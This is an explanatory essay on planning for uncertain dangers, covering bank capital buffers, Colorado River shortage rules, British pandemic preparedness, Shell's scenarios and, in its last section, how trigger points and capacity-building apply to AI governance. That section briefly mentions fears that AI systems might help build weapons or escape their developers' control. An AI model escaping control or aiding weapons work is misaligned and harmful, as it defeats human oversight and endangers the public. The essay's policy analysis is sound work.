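On 11 March 2020, twelve days before Britain's first lockdown, the Bank cut the buffer rate to zero. It estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden cut its rate from 2.5 percent to zero, Norway from 2.5 to 1, and Hong Kong from 2 to 1. None of them needed the credit gap to recognise that a crisis had begun. But the United States, Italy and Spain had never set a rate above zero.

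Banks near their capital limits lent less in the pandemic. *Un-used Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs during the Pandemic* (2021), by Jose Berrospide, Arun Gupta and Matthew Seay, compared American banks that entered the crisis close to their required buffers with banks that had more capital to spare. Banks near the limit cut their loan commitments to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percent more each quarter than the others did, and were more likely to end a lending relationship. Cyril Couaillier and colleagues found a similar pattern among European banks in *Caution: Do Not Cross!* (2022), although government loan guarantees weakened the effect.

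This is good evidence that a shortage of spare capital restrains lending, but weaker evidence of how much the release itself achieved, because governments were guaranteeing loans and central banks were offering cheap funds in the same weeks. Earlier evidence from Spain avoids that problem. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues studied a rule introduced there in 2000 that made banks set money aside in good years. After the 2008 crisis, banks whose reserves were 1 percentage point larger relative to their loans gave firms about 9 percentage points more credit.

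Since 2020 many regulators have adopted a positive buffer rate for normal times, so that they have something to release even if a crisis comes without a credit boom before it. Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands set the rate at 2 percent, Ireland at 1.5 and Australia at 1. The Basel Committee supported the practice in 2022. The buffer now applies even when there is no warning of a crisis, but it has a yearly cost because banks have to fund more of their lending with capital. Markus Behn and colleagues, in *Buying Insurance at Low Economic Cost* (2024), found no significant fall in lending when European regulators raised buffers after the pandemic. But banks were unusually profitable then and had capital to spare, so the result may not hold when they are weaker.

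The Bank of England reduced this cost in another way. When it chose 2 percent as its normal rate in December 2019, it planned to lower other requirements by a similar amount, so that banks would hold about as much protection as before but regulators could release more of it.

### Promises that are not worth keeping

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that letting officials choose what to do when the time comes may not be best, even if they care about the public and understand the problem. People act on what they expect the government to do later, so a government can have good reason to make a promise and then, once people have responded to it, good reason to break it.

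One of their examples was a flood plain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a house there is worth 20 more to its owners than a house elsewhere. A flood would do 50 of damage, and a wall to prevent it would cost 30. The government announces that it will never build the wall. If people believe this, they build elsewhere, because building on the plain would gain them 20 and lose them 50. But if they build on the plain anyway, the government builds the wall, because it costs less than the damage. People foresee this, so they build on the plain and gain 20. Taxpayers pay 30, and the country is 10 worse off than if everyone had believed the announcement.

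The government in the example makes no mistake at any stage, but building the wall is its best choice once the houses exist, and this undermines the promise not to build it that would have kept people away. Better information would not help, but a law that made the wall very hard to approve might. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could write rules for economic policy that took effect only after two years. The delay would stop legislators from changing the rules to suit current conditions.

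Water users on the Colorado River may have learned to expect payment for saving water in a shortage. After the states missed the 2022 deadline, the federal government paid for most of the savings it had threatened to impose. The payments probably cost less than a court fight or an empty reservoir would have, but a farmer who expects to be paid in the next shortage has less reason to save water before it.

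Bank capital buffers depend on regulators keeping two promises: to raise the buffer rate during a boom, and not to raise it again too soon after a release. The first is hard to keep because banks are making money and critics can point out that nothing is wrong. The second matters because banks that expect an early increase will save the freed capital for it. In March 2020 the Bank of England said that no increase would take effect for at least two years, and none did. Setting a positive rate for normal times makes the first promise easier to keep, because regulators no longer have to convince critics that a boom has started.

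Kydland and Prescott's argument is limited under deep uncertainty because, in their models, the government and the public know how the economy works, so a good rule stays good. The unemployment threshold and the credit guide were reasonable but turned out to fit the economy badly. If the Bank of England had promised to raise rates automatically when unemployment fell to 7 percent, it would have had to break its promise or damage the recovery.

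### Automatic action or a fresh decision

Automatic action works best when people can measure the danger directly, when nobody can easily manipulate the measure, and when the people who must act have strong reasons to delay. Lake Mead met most of these conditions. Officials need more discretion if the indicator is only a proxy for something they cannot observe, as unemployment was for spare capacity. Existing laws may also hinder automatic action, as Walker warned.

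There are useful arrangements between the two:

- The action takes effect at the trigger point unless a named body votes to stop it and publishes its reasons.
- Reaching the trigger point requires a decision by a fixed date, with an explanation if officials decide to do nothing.
- A modest first step is automatic, and larger steps need a decision.

The Colorado rules show the weakness of the last arrangement. Small cuts were automatic, but below 1,000 feet the states had agreed only to talk. The 2026 rules also switch to consultation at 1,010 feet, 60 feet above the level at which Hoover Dam stops producing electricity. Negotiators left these cases open because they could not agree who should bear very large losses. But bargaining is unlikely to be easier when the reservoir is nearly empty and each state knows exactly what it stands to lose. A harsh default, such as a fixed percentage cut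 for everyone, would at least give the states a reason to agree on something better.

### Learning or evasion?

People who move a threshold almost always say that they have learned something. Sometimes they have, and a rule against any change would force them to act on numbers they know to be wrong. An outsider can judge the change by asking four questions:

1. *Is the new evidence about the danger or about the cost of acting?* Evidence that the indicator no longer tracks the danger is a good reason to move the threshold. If officials have only discovered that the action is painful, they usually knew that when they set it.
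2. *Would they have made the change when the indicator was far from the threshold?* If the argument persuades people only when action is due, it is probably an excuse.
3. *Would they have accepted equally strong evidence for acting sooner?* People who only ever move a threshold away from themselves are probably avoiding it.
4. *Does the replacement still commit them to something that outsiders can check?* Somebody who has learned that a number is wrong can normally name a better number, or a date for choosing one.

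A change that passes all four questions is learning. If it fails the first and last because officials cite only the cost of acting and leave nothing to check, it is evasion. In mixed cases, the last question matters most, because an honest mistake about a checkable number will be discovered later. The same questions apply when AI companies revise the danger levels in their safety policies.

London's decision to bring forward the choice of a new barrier from 2050 to 2040 passes this test easily, as does the 2019 Colorado River agreement, which made cuts start earlier and go deeper. The August 2022 deadline fails it. By then the river was no healthier than in June, and the government set no new date for imposing the cuts. This was more reckless than it looked after the wet winter that followed.

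The 2026 rules are harder to judge. The government accepted a larger cut because of evidence that the old rules had failed, which counts in its favour. But it also dropped cuts that would have grown as Lake Mead fell, and promised to consult instead, so outsiders can check the first two years but very little after that.

The Bank of England does well on the first question, since low inflation and weak pay were real evidence that 7 percent meant less than it had thought. It does worse on the last, because it replaced a public number with its own estimate of spare capacity. It could have prepared for this in 2013 by saying what it would do if unemployment fell to 7 percent early and wages had hardly moved. Instead, it listed three reasons it might raise rates before unemployment fell that far.

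## Does planning help when the emergency is not the one planned for?

In March 2020 the Bank of England responded to Covid-19 by releasing a buffer that banks had built up against a credit bust. Most of the British government met the pandemic with plans made for influenza. Covid-19 is therefore a fair test of Eisenhower's claim that planning is still valuable when the plan does not fit the emergency. Britain's response can also be compared with those of other countries, whereas his story about the staff college offered no comparison.

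### Britain's influenza strategy

Britain's only pandemic strategy, which the Department of Health published in November 2011, assumed an influenza virus that would make half the population ill and kill 2.5 percent of those with symptoms. In 2020 that would have meant up to 837,500 deaths. Officials expected that they could adapt the strategy to other diseases, an idea that became the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything".

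In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024), who chaired Britain's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that the government virtually abandoned its strategy as soon as it faced the real one.

Choosing the wrong virus may not have been the strategy's main mistake, although the phrase "wrong pandemic" suggests it was. The strategy also assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so it aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. It did not cover suppression, which means pushing infections down so hard that most people never catch the disease. It advised healthy people to carry on with normal life and relied on them to follow official advice voluntarily. One epidemiologist told the inquiry that the government had "contrived in real time" the stay-at-home order it issued on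 23 March 2020.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told Hallett that this assumption was a much bigger error than planning for influenza. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but several scientists made a similar point. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, the statistician Thomas House said the claim that Britain had prepared for flu and not Covid made little sense to him. Another scientist thought the plans were as unfit for influenza as for other viruses, because they ignored the option of holding back the wave until a vaccine arrived. If so, Britain would also have struggled with a severe influenza pandemic, and we can learn less about unforeseen emergencies from its failure than the phrase "wrong pandemic" suggests.

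Britain also had plans for rare and very deadly infections such as Ebola. These included isolation and contact tracing, in which health workers find people a patient may have infected. But these plans were meant for small numbers of patients, and the four new treatment centres for airborne diseases had two beds each. Covid-19 spread like influenza but required some of the methods used against Ebola, on a scale nobody had prepared for.

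### Two exercises

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The organisers set it in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus was already widespread, so nobody could practise stopping it. Even so, the exercise showed that Britain's plans and resources were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

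The government set up a board to fix the problems, but the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, partly because the government was preparing for another emergency, leaving the European Union without a deal. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) records that the government's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to that work.

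Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, was closer to what happened in 2020. Its scenario was an outbreak in England of MERS, a deadly disease caused, like COVID-19, by a coronavirus. The outbreak began with three patients and grew to 50 cases with about 650 contacts. The participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people in its own MERS outbreak the year before. They asked for a briefing paper on the Korean experience, a plan to expand testing, and a comparison of compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health did not assign these tasks to anyone, and nobody wrote the Korean paper.

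Some British officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak four years before Covid-19 and had asked several of the right questions. The exercise gave them the familiarity with the problem that Eisenhower valued, but the department did not use it to prepare tests, quarantine sites or trained staff.

### What Britain could reuse

Some preparations were still useful in 2020:

| Preparation | Original purpose | Use in 2020 |
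|---|---|---|
| Draft Pandemic Influenza Bill | severe influenza | became the basis of the Coronavirus Act |
| Protocol for studying the first few hundred cases | any new infection | Public Health England adapted it |
| Contact tracers | small outbreaks of dangerous diseases | traced all known community cases until 16 March, then stopped as infections rose |
| Stock of masks, gloves and aprons | 15 weeks of influenza in hospitals | helped at first, but ran low within weeks |
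| Contracts for more protective equipment | refilling the stock | suppliers could not deliver |
| Treasury plans for financial rescues | a banking crisis | officials drew on them for job support |

The documents were easiest to adapt because officials could rewrite them in days. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of receiving it. But ministers issued the lockdown rules for England under a public health law from 1984, so the Act's quick passage mattered less than it may seem.

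The physical stocks did worse, for reasons explained in *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026). The planners had sized the stock for hospital patients with symptoms, but people without symptoms also spread Covid-19, and care homes needed protection too. Much of the stock had expired. England held 3.8 million masks of one important type, and officials expected only 1.3 million of them to be usable by April. In June 2019 an expert committee had recommended buying 20 million gowns. The next board discussed this in October, and buying began in February 2020, so England, Scotland and Wales entered the pandemic with no gowns in stock.

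The contracts were supposed to refill the stock in an emergency, and officials checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver. But in a pandemic every country needs the same equipment at once, and much of it came from China. The government had no other plan for emergency buying, so it improvised. It spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment, of which almost £10 billion was wasted.

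Officials had no detailed plans for supporting wages, handling disruption to schools, or finding and helping people who had to shield at home. A government review in February and March 2020 rated 82 percent of pandemic plans as unable to meet the demands of a real incident. Most of the plans were poor even for influenza, so it is hard to say how much a good set would have helped.

Preparing for a disorderly exit from the European Union took staff away from pandemic work, but officials told the auditors that it also improved some departments' ability to handle a crisis. The pandemic response used medical supplies stockpiled for the exit. Planning for one emergency therefore helped with another, though the evidence that departments became better at handling a crisis comes from their own officials.

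Britain's medical research system adapted especially well. The government had committed only about £3.8 million since 2009 to studies that could start as soon as a pandemic began. But hospitals already had research nurses and a national network for running trials, which they used mainly to study ordinary diseases. In March 2020 Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University used this network to start the RECOVERY trial. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

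### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had learned about coronaviruses from a worse experience. In 2015 a traveller returning from the Middle East started a MERS outbreak that infected 186 people, most of them in hospitals, and killed 38. The government angered the public by refusing at first to name the hospitals.

Afterwards, legislators allowed health officials to use phone locations, card payments and security cameras to trace patients' movements in an outbreak. Regulators gained the power to approve a new diagnostic test in an emergency before the usual full review. Hallett notes that the country also added isolation beds and built up a network of public and private laboratories.

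On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases of Covid-19, health officials met representatives of more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station. The officials asked for a test and promised rapid approval. *How Korea trounced U.S. in race to test people for coronavirus* (Chad Terhune and colleagues, Reuters, 2020) reports that the first company received approval about a week later. By mid-March the country had tested more than 290,000 people.

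By the end of 2020 South Korea had recorded about 900 deaths from Covid-19, or about 17 per million people. Britain had recorded more than 70,000, or about 1,100 per million. But we cannot safely credit most of this difference to the reforms after MERS. Japan had no MERS outbreak and tested far fewer people, yet it recorded fewer than 30 deaths per million that year. Border controls, the habit of mask-wearing and public behaviour may have mattered as much as any law.

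The evidence is much stronger for the speed of testing, because each step is visible. Legislators and regulators created a power, officials used it within days, and companies produced tests. The tracing powers also worked as intended, but local authorities published patients' movements in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify the patients, and the national human rights commission objected.

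South Korea also benefited because the new emergency resembled the old one. In December 2019, its disease control agency had rehearsed a response to an unknown pneumonia in a family returning from China. South Korea's experience shows that preparing for one coronavirus can help with another. It is weaker evidence that such preparation would help with a disease spread by water or insects, against which contact tracing may do little.

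### A vaccine for an unknown virus

Vaccine researchers had prepared for a virus that did not yet exist by studying its relatives. A coronavirus's spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and the immune system responds best to the earlier shape. In 2017 a group including Jason McLellan and Barney Graham, who worked at an American government vaccine centre, showed that two small changes could hold the MERS virus's spike in that shape.

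Other scientists had worked for decades on messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. A messenger RNA vaccine makes the body's cells produce a harmless part of the virus. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that changing one of the molecule's building blocks stopped it from causing a damaging immune reaction. A manufacturer could then make a vaccine against a new virus by replacing the instructions and keeping most of the process.

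Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new virus in January 2020. Within days, the American company Moderna and the government researchers had settled on a design that included the two changes from the MERS work. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, 63 days after they chose the design. Kizzmekia Corbett and colleagues credited the earlier work in the title of their paper, *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine design enabled by prototype pathogen preparedness* (2020). A prototype pathogen is a virus that researchers study to prepare for others in its family.

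The German company CureVac's vaccine offers a rough comparison. It used the same stabilised spike but unmodified RNA building blocks, and was only about 48 percent effective in a large trial, whereas the vaccines from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech had reached about 95 percent. CureVac also used a lower dose and ran its trial when newer variants were spreading, so the unmodified RNA may explain only part of the gap.

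The COVID-19 vaccines are some of the best evidence that preparation can help with an unforeseen event, because the same molecular changes appear in earlier coronavirus research and in the finished vaccines. But the preparation worked because the new virus belonged to a family that scientists had already studied. Developers have tried for four decades to make an HIV vaccine without success, although they know far more about HIV than anyone knew about the new coronavirus in January 2020. The COVID-19 vaccines also depended on governments paying for factories and large trials before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

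### Britain's changes since the pandemic

Several senior officials told Hallett that Britain had relied too much on plans for particular diseases. They wanted general capabilities, such as testing, data systems and trained staff, that people could combine to suit any disease. In March 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 document. According to National Health Executive, a trade magazine, the government will expand mass testing and contact tracing services, hold larger stocks of laboratory chemicals, and draft a bill with legal options for different kinds of disease.

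According to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, the health service is now writing response plans for each route of transmission, starting with diseases that spread through the air. This is a sensible way to handle deep uncertainty. Nobody can list every virus that might appear, but diseases spread by only a few routes, and each route calls for different policy levers.

In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, which the health minister called the largest pandemic simulation in British history (UK Parliament, *Pandemic Preparedness*, 2025). The organisers chose a new enterovirus from a fictional island instead of influenza or a coronavirus. Enterovirus infections are usually mild but can cause meningitis or paralysis (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Unlike Cygnus, the exercise began when the disease emerged and included attempts to contain it.

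The government used early findings from Pegasus in its new strategy but does not plan to publish the full report until winter 2026, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the participants coped. In an earlier, smaller rehearsal, local emergency planners from 17 areas complained of inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. After Cygnus and Alice, how well participants coped in Pegasus matters less than whether anyone will have to carry out the recommendations by a fixed date.

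### Preparedness scores and deaths

Comparing two countries leaves many explanations open, so researchers have also looked for a pattern across many countries. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, but both then suffered badly from Covid-19.

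The first studies found no sign that a high score protected people. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores with their recorded deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths (correlation 0.31). After adjusting for other differences, they found that the share of people aged 65 and over predicted deaths but the index did not.

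Recorded deaths can be a very misleading measure of how well preparation worked. Suppose a virus kills 5 percent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 percent of younger ones. In a rich country, 20 percent of people are over 65, and good preparation limits infections to 20 percent of the population. In a poor country, only 4 percent are over 65, but 40 percent of the population catches the virus. The rich country has about 2,160 deaths per million people, compared with about 1,180 in the poor one. If the rich country records all its deaths and the poor one records only a quarter, the rich country appears to have about seven times the death rate, even though its people were half as likely to be infected.

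Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct both problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, which include unrecorded Covid-19 deaths. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths expected from its age structure and adjusted for national income. With these changes, countries with higher scores had lower mortality (regression coefficient −0.21, 95 percent confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08).

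This result is encouraging, but it did not hold when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which rely more on officially reported deaths. Some of the researchers had also helped to produce the index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (The Lancet, 2022), another large study that accounted for age, covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no meaningful relation between scores on the index and either estimated infections or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and, especially, one another.

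None of these studies can show cause and effect. Countries with high scores differ from others in wealth, openness to travel and quality of government, and no statistical adjustment is likely to account for all these differences. The index also measures whether a country has a capability, but not whether its leaders will use it. At most, the studies suggest that general preparation may have saved lives and that the early findings were a poor reason to dismiss such preparation.

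### Shell and the oil shock

The best-known business case is the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In *Career tip*, Mansharamani (2015) gives the popular account that Shell's planners imagined an oil price shock before it happened in 1973, so "Shell thrived" while other companies struggled. He offers no figures to support this.

Pierre Wack, who led the scenario work, gave the main account of it in two 1985 articles, *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* and *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*. His team's first scenarios, in 1971, only quantified uncertainties that managers already knew about, and did not help them decide anything. The team then looked for future events that earlier ones had already made inevitable. Wack compared this to predicting, after heavy rain at the head of the Ganges, that the river will flood downstream within days.

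In September 1972 Shell's planning team told the company's top managers that a severe oil shortage and a sharp price rise were likely by the middle of the decade. Demand was already rising fast, while some exporting countries earned more than they could usefully spend and had little reason to keep increasing production. The team thought prices could stay low only if several very unlikely things happened together. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

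Wack and his colleague Kees van der Heijden said Shell's refining managers then reacted faster than their competitors. The managers expected demand to grow more slowly, so they held back on new capacity and invested in equipment that turns heavy oil into more valuable products such as petrol. Their account is plausible, and the planners gave their presentations before the shock, so they did not invent their foresight afterwards. But both men were describing the success of their own work.

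The larger claims are weaker. Some versions of the story say Shell rose from among the smallest of the major oil companies to nearly the largest, but it was already second in size before the crisis. It also owned less Middle Eastern oil than BP relative to its sales, so it had less to lose when governments there took over the oilfields. Shell made expensive mistakes too. In 1973 it agreed to buy half of an American nuclear reactor business, which lost large sums. In 1976 its French subsidiary took delivery of the *Batillus*, one of the largest ships ever built, and sold it for scrap nine years later because the world had too many tankers.

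Historians only partly support the story. Keetie Sluyterman's *Keeping Competitive in Turbulent Markets* (2007), a history that Shell commissioned, describes the scenarios but also the company's disappointing ventures in coal, metals and nuclear power. Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2020) treats the scenarios largely as a way for Shell to shape how others thought about the future of energy. Neither book shows that the scenarios made Shell more profitable.

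Even if Wack's account is entirely correct, it describes a danger that the planners largely foresaw. They predicted the shortage and the price rise, though not the war or the date. Shell is therefore a poor test of Eisenhower's claim, though it is a good example of preparing for a danger that others ignored.

### If-then plans

Psychologists have tested planning much more rigorously than historians can, though on a smaller scale. An if-then plan, or implementation intention, is a personal version of a trigger point. It links a situation to an action, as in "if I have finished breakfast, I will take my pill". The plan makes the situation easier to notice and the response more automatic, so the person does not have to decide again.

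*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. People who planned when, where and how to act did better at reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, which puts the average person with a plan ahead of about 74 percent of those without one. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) covered 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. The effects were larger when people were highly motivated, rehearsed the plan and put it in a strict if-then form.

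The effects of planning in daily life can be modest. In *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates* (2011), Katherine Milkman and colleagues sent a company's employees reminders about free flu vaccinations. Some reminders also asked people to write down the date and time they would go, which raised the vaccination rate from 33 to 37 percent.

These experiments are good evidence that trigger points can help people act on intentions they already have. But they concern situations that people could name in advance, because an if-then plan has to specify when to act. A plan to take a pill after breakfast doesn't help when the pharmacy has run out. Organisations also differ from individuals because several people may have to notice the event and agree on the response.

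A specific plan may even make people less flexible. *Committed but Closed-Minded* (E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister, 2012) found that people with such a plan could be less likely to take another opportunity to reach the same goal. British officials may have had a similar difficulty when they began with influenza plans in 2020, but a laboratory study of small tasks cannot establish that.

### What carries over

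Preparations for one emergency seem to help in another when they depend on features the two share. A drug trial network works for almost any disease that brings many patients to hospital. An emergency power to approve tests works for any infection that a laboratory can detect. A stock of masks is useful only if the disease spreads through the air, and a detailed estimate of hospital deaths may be useful for only one virus. Planners can ask what would have to stay the same for each preparation to work, much as they would use Dewar's method to identify the assumptions a plan depends on.

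The evidence is strongest for scientific knowledge and research capacity, because the vaccines and trials can be traced to earlier work. It is fairly strong for legal powers and procedures that officials could adapt quickly, as in South Korea. Stocks helped in Britain, but only to the extent that they had been well maintained.

Staff trained for one emergency can also help in another. In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of well over ten million people. Nigeria had no experience with the disease, but it had an emergency centre for wiping out polio, with staff who knew how to manage data and find people in the city. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (2014), by Faisal Shuaib and colleagues, describes how officials used the polio programme's staff and structure to set up an Ebola centre. Health workers made about 18,500 visits to follow almost 900 contacts. Twenty people fell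 ill and eight died before the outbreak ended. Nigeria was also lucky that the first patient went to a hospital where an alert doctor refused to let him leave.

Eisenhower's central claim was that planning helps people understand the problem better. The evidence for this is the weakest, mostly testimony from people who took part. In Britain, the officials who discussed quarantine in Exercise Alice understood part of the problem well, but this did little good because nobody was responsible for acting on what they knew.

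Researchers could test the claim more directly by asking some teams of emergency managers to plan for a flood, giving other teams unrelated work for the same time, and then presenting all of them with an unexpected power failure. If the flood planners did better, planning itself would have helped. Giving a third group only a general list of contacts and resources would show whether teams needed the plan at all.

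## How is the approach being applied to AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a kind of emergency that nobody has seen, whereas emergency planners have experience with floods, pandemics and power failures. Experts disagree about whether such an emergency will happen. Some fear AI systems that help people build weapons or that escape their developers' control. Others expect mostly faster economic growth and better medicine, and think bad regulation is the greater danger. They disagree about how AI systems will behave, how likely the outcomes are and how to value them, so the uncertainty is deep in all three senses.

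### Lead times when progress doubles

AI systems improve exponentially, unlike the sea, which rises by a few millimetres a year. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the doubling time of this measure at about four months. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months over the longer period since 2019.

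Suppose a government wants strict safeguards in force before AI systems can do a month of skilled work, about 160 hours, without help. For the rising sea, planners subtracted the rise they expected during the lead time. Here they have to divide:

trigger point = limit ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

| Time horizon doubles every | Decision due if the government needs 24 months | Decision due if it needs 8 months |
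|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 hours | 40 hours |
| 7 months | 15 hours | 72 hours |

A government that needs two years to respond must act when the indicator reaches either 2.5 or 15 hours, depending on which rate continues. These trigger points differ by a factor of six, while those for the town's sea defences differed by less than a factor of two. If the government prepares its laws, staff and tests in advance and so needs only eight months, its trigger points also differ by less than a factor of two.

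Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, warn that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible laws. They add that institutions often fail to take compounding growth seriously. The International Energy Agency, for example, kept predicting for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year.

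### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid strict rules for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm they may cause or how best to govern them.
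3. A technology with so much military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

They do not defend the first assumption, and leave that debate to others. The fourth is the most important for timing, because a government that could hire and legislate within a month could simply wait. Their main proposals are:

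- *Reporting and transparency.* Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information to a government agency. In 2024 the US government proposed a reporting rule that, by Winter and Bullock's estimate, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. It abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.
- *Audits.* Independent auditors would check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it.
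- *Whistleblower protection.* Californian law protects staff who report lawbreaking, but its special protection for warnings about catastrophic risk covers only those who work on such risks. A bill in Congress would protect anyone at an AI company who reports a substantial danger, even if nobody has broken a law.
- *Testing capacity.* Governments would fund their own evaluators and support independent ones. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much money as the American equivalent receives.
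- *Staff.* Agencies would hire more experts than they need today. The United States could also keep a reserve of outside specialists to call on in an emergency.
- *Adjustable definitions.* A regulator, and not the legislature, would define which AI models a law covers, and would update the definition as the technology changed.

Almost none of these measures would make an AI system safer on its own. Most would improve the government's indicators or shorten the time it needs to carry out later decisions, much as tide gauges and finished designs would help a town that may need a higher sea wall.

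Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because of how much they would spend on it. They argue that governments should put almost any amount of money, effort and political capital into its measures, as long as these do not hold back innovation. They say that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being useless, the remaining 5 percent would justify the spending a thousand times over.

This argument goes too far. A 5 percent chance of success justifies a programme only if success is worth more than twenty times the cost. For a $1 billion programme, that means more than $20 billion, which is small compared with the value of an industrial revolution. But a measure may succeed and still change very little. The argument also doesn't help a government choose among measures, since nearly all of them pass this test. Political capital and expert staff are limited, so one measure can crowd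 out another. The essay describes governments struggling to hire people whom companies may pay ten or a hundred times as much.

### Too much preparation, or too little?

Some critics think existing laws and voluntary standards are enough. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, defends "permissionless innovation", which lets companies try new things without prior approval. Supporters can point to nuclear power, which heavy regulation made so expensive that countries kept burning dirtier fuels, and many people died early from the air pollution.

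Winter and Bullock reply that this argument depends on AI remaining an ordinary technology. Nobody proposes a free market in nuclear weapons, and an AI system that could transform the world would probably have military uses of comparable importance. They also warn that an unprepared government will eventually regulate in a hurry, which would be worse for companies than competent regulation. This is a good reply to people who expect very capable AI, but it has little force against someone who thinks AI will develop slowly and so rejects the premise that it will become more than an ordinary technology.

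A better objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede that they cannot rule this out, and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also worry that a government could use its control over AI to punish opponents. To them, the US government appeared to be doing this when it used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against Anthropic during a contract dispute. They therefore left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. This precaution is reasonable, but it leaves their portfolio without a fast way to stop a dangerous system.

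Some people instead want strict rules now, such as a ban on some research or a licence that requires companies to prove a system is safe. They fear that by the time the danger is plain, AI will be too deeply embedded in the economy to control, as in Collingridge's dilemma. Winter and Bullock answer that governments are bad at predicting technology. The personal computer made the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law about home taping, mostly obsolete almost at once. They also argue that bad rules are hard to remove and that authoritarian countries would continue the research.

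They also argue on practical grounds that the strictest proposals, such as a treaty against developing frontier AI (the industry's term for the most capable systems of the day), have no realistic chance in the near future, so even people who want them should support capacity-building in the meantime. This argument is persuasive up to a point, since better information would help a strict regulator too.

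But the difficulty of passing laws also counts against waiting. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock cite this figure in a different argument, against blocking state laws before any federal law exists. If a well-staffed agency found clear evidence of danger but needed a new statute before it could act, the delay it was meant to avoid would happen in Congress. A law passed in advance that takes effect only when a stated condition is met would avoid this. Winter and Bullock briefly recommend such laws.

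### Planning for early and late arrival

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses the disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that it would almost certainly come by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date for AI that can do all remote work.

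Ord thinks planners should not commit to one view of when transformative AI will arrive, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are very unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, considers 2028 the most likely single year for a system that matches top experts at almost every mental task, but he sees only a 27 percent chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years.

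He warns officials against two mistakes. The first is choosing whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting and carries on as if it won't. The second is waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until the events have begun and only crude responses are left.

Ord therefore recommends preparing for both early and late arrival of advanced AI. He thinks governments should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. But some people should work on projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. By 2035 the leading companies, the US government and the supply of computer chips may all have changed, so plans tailored to today's politics could be useless.

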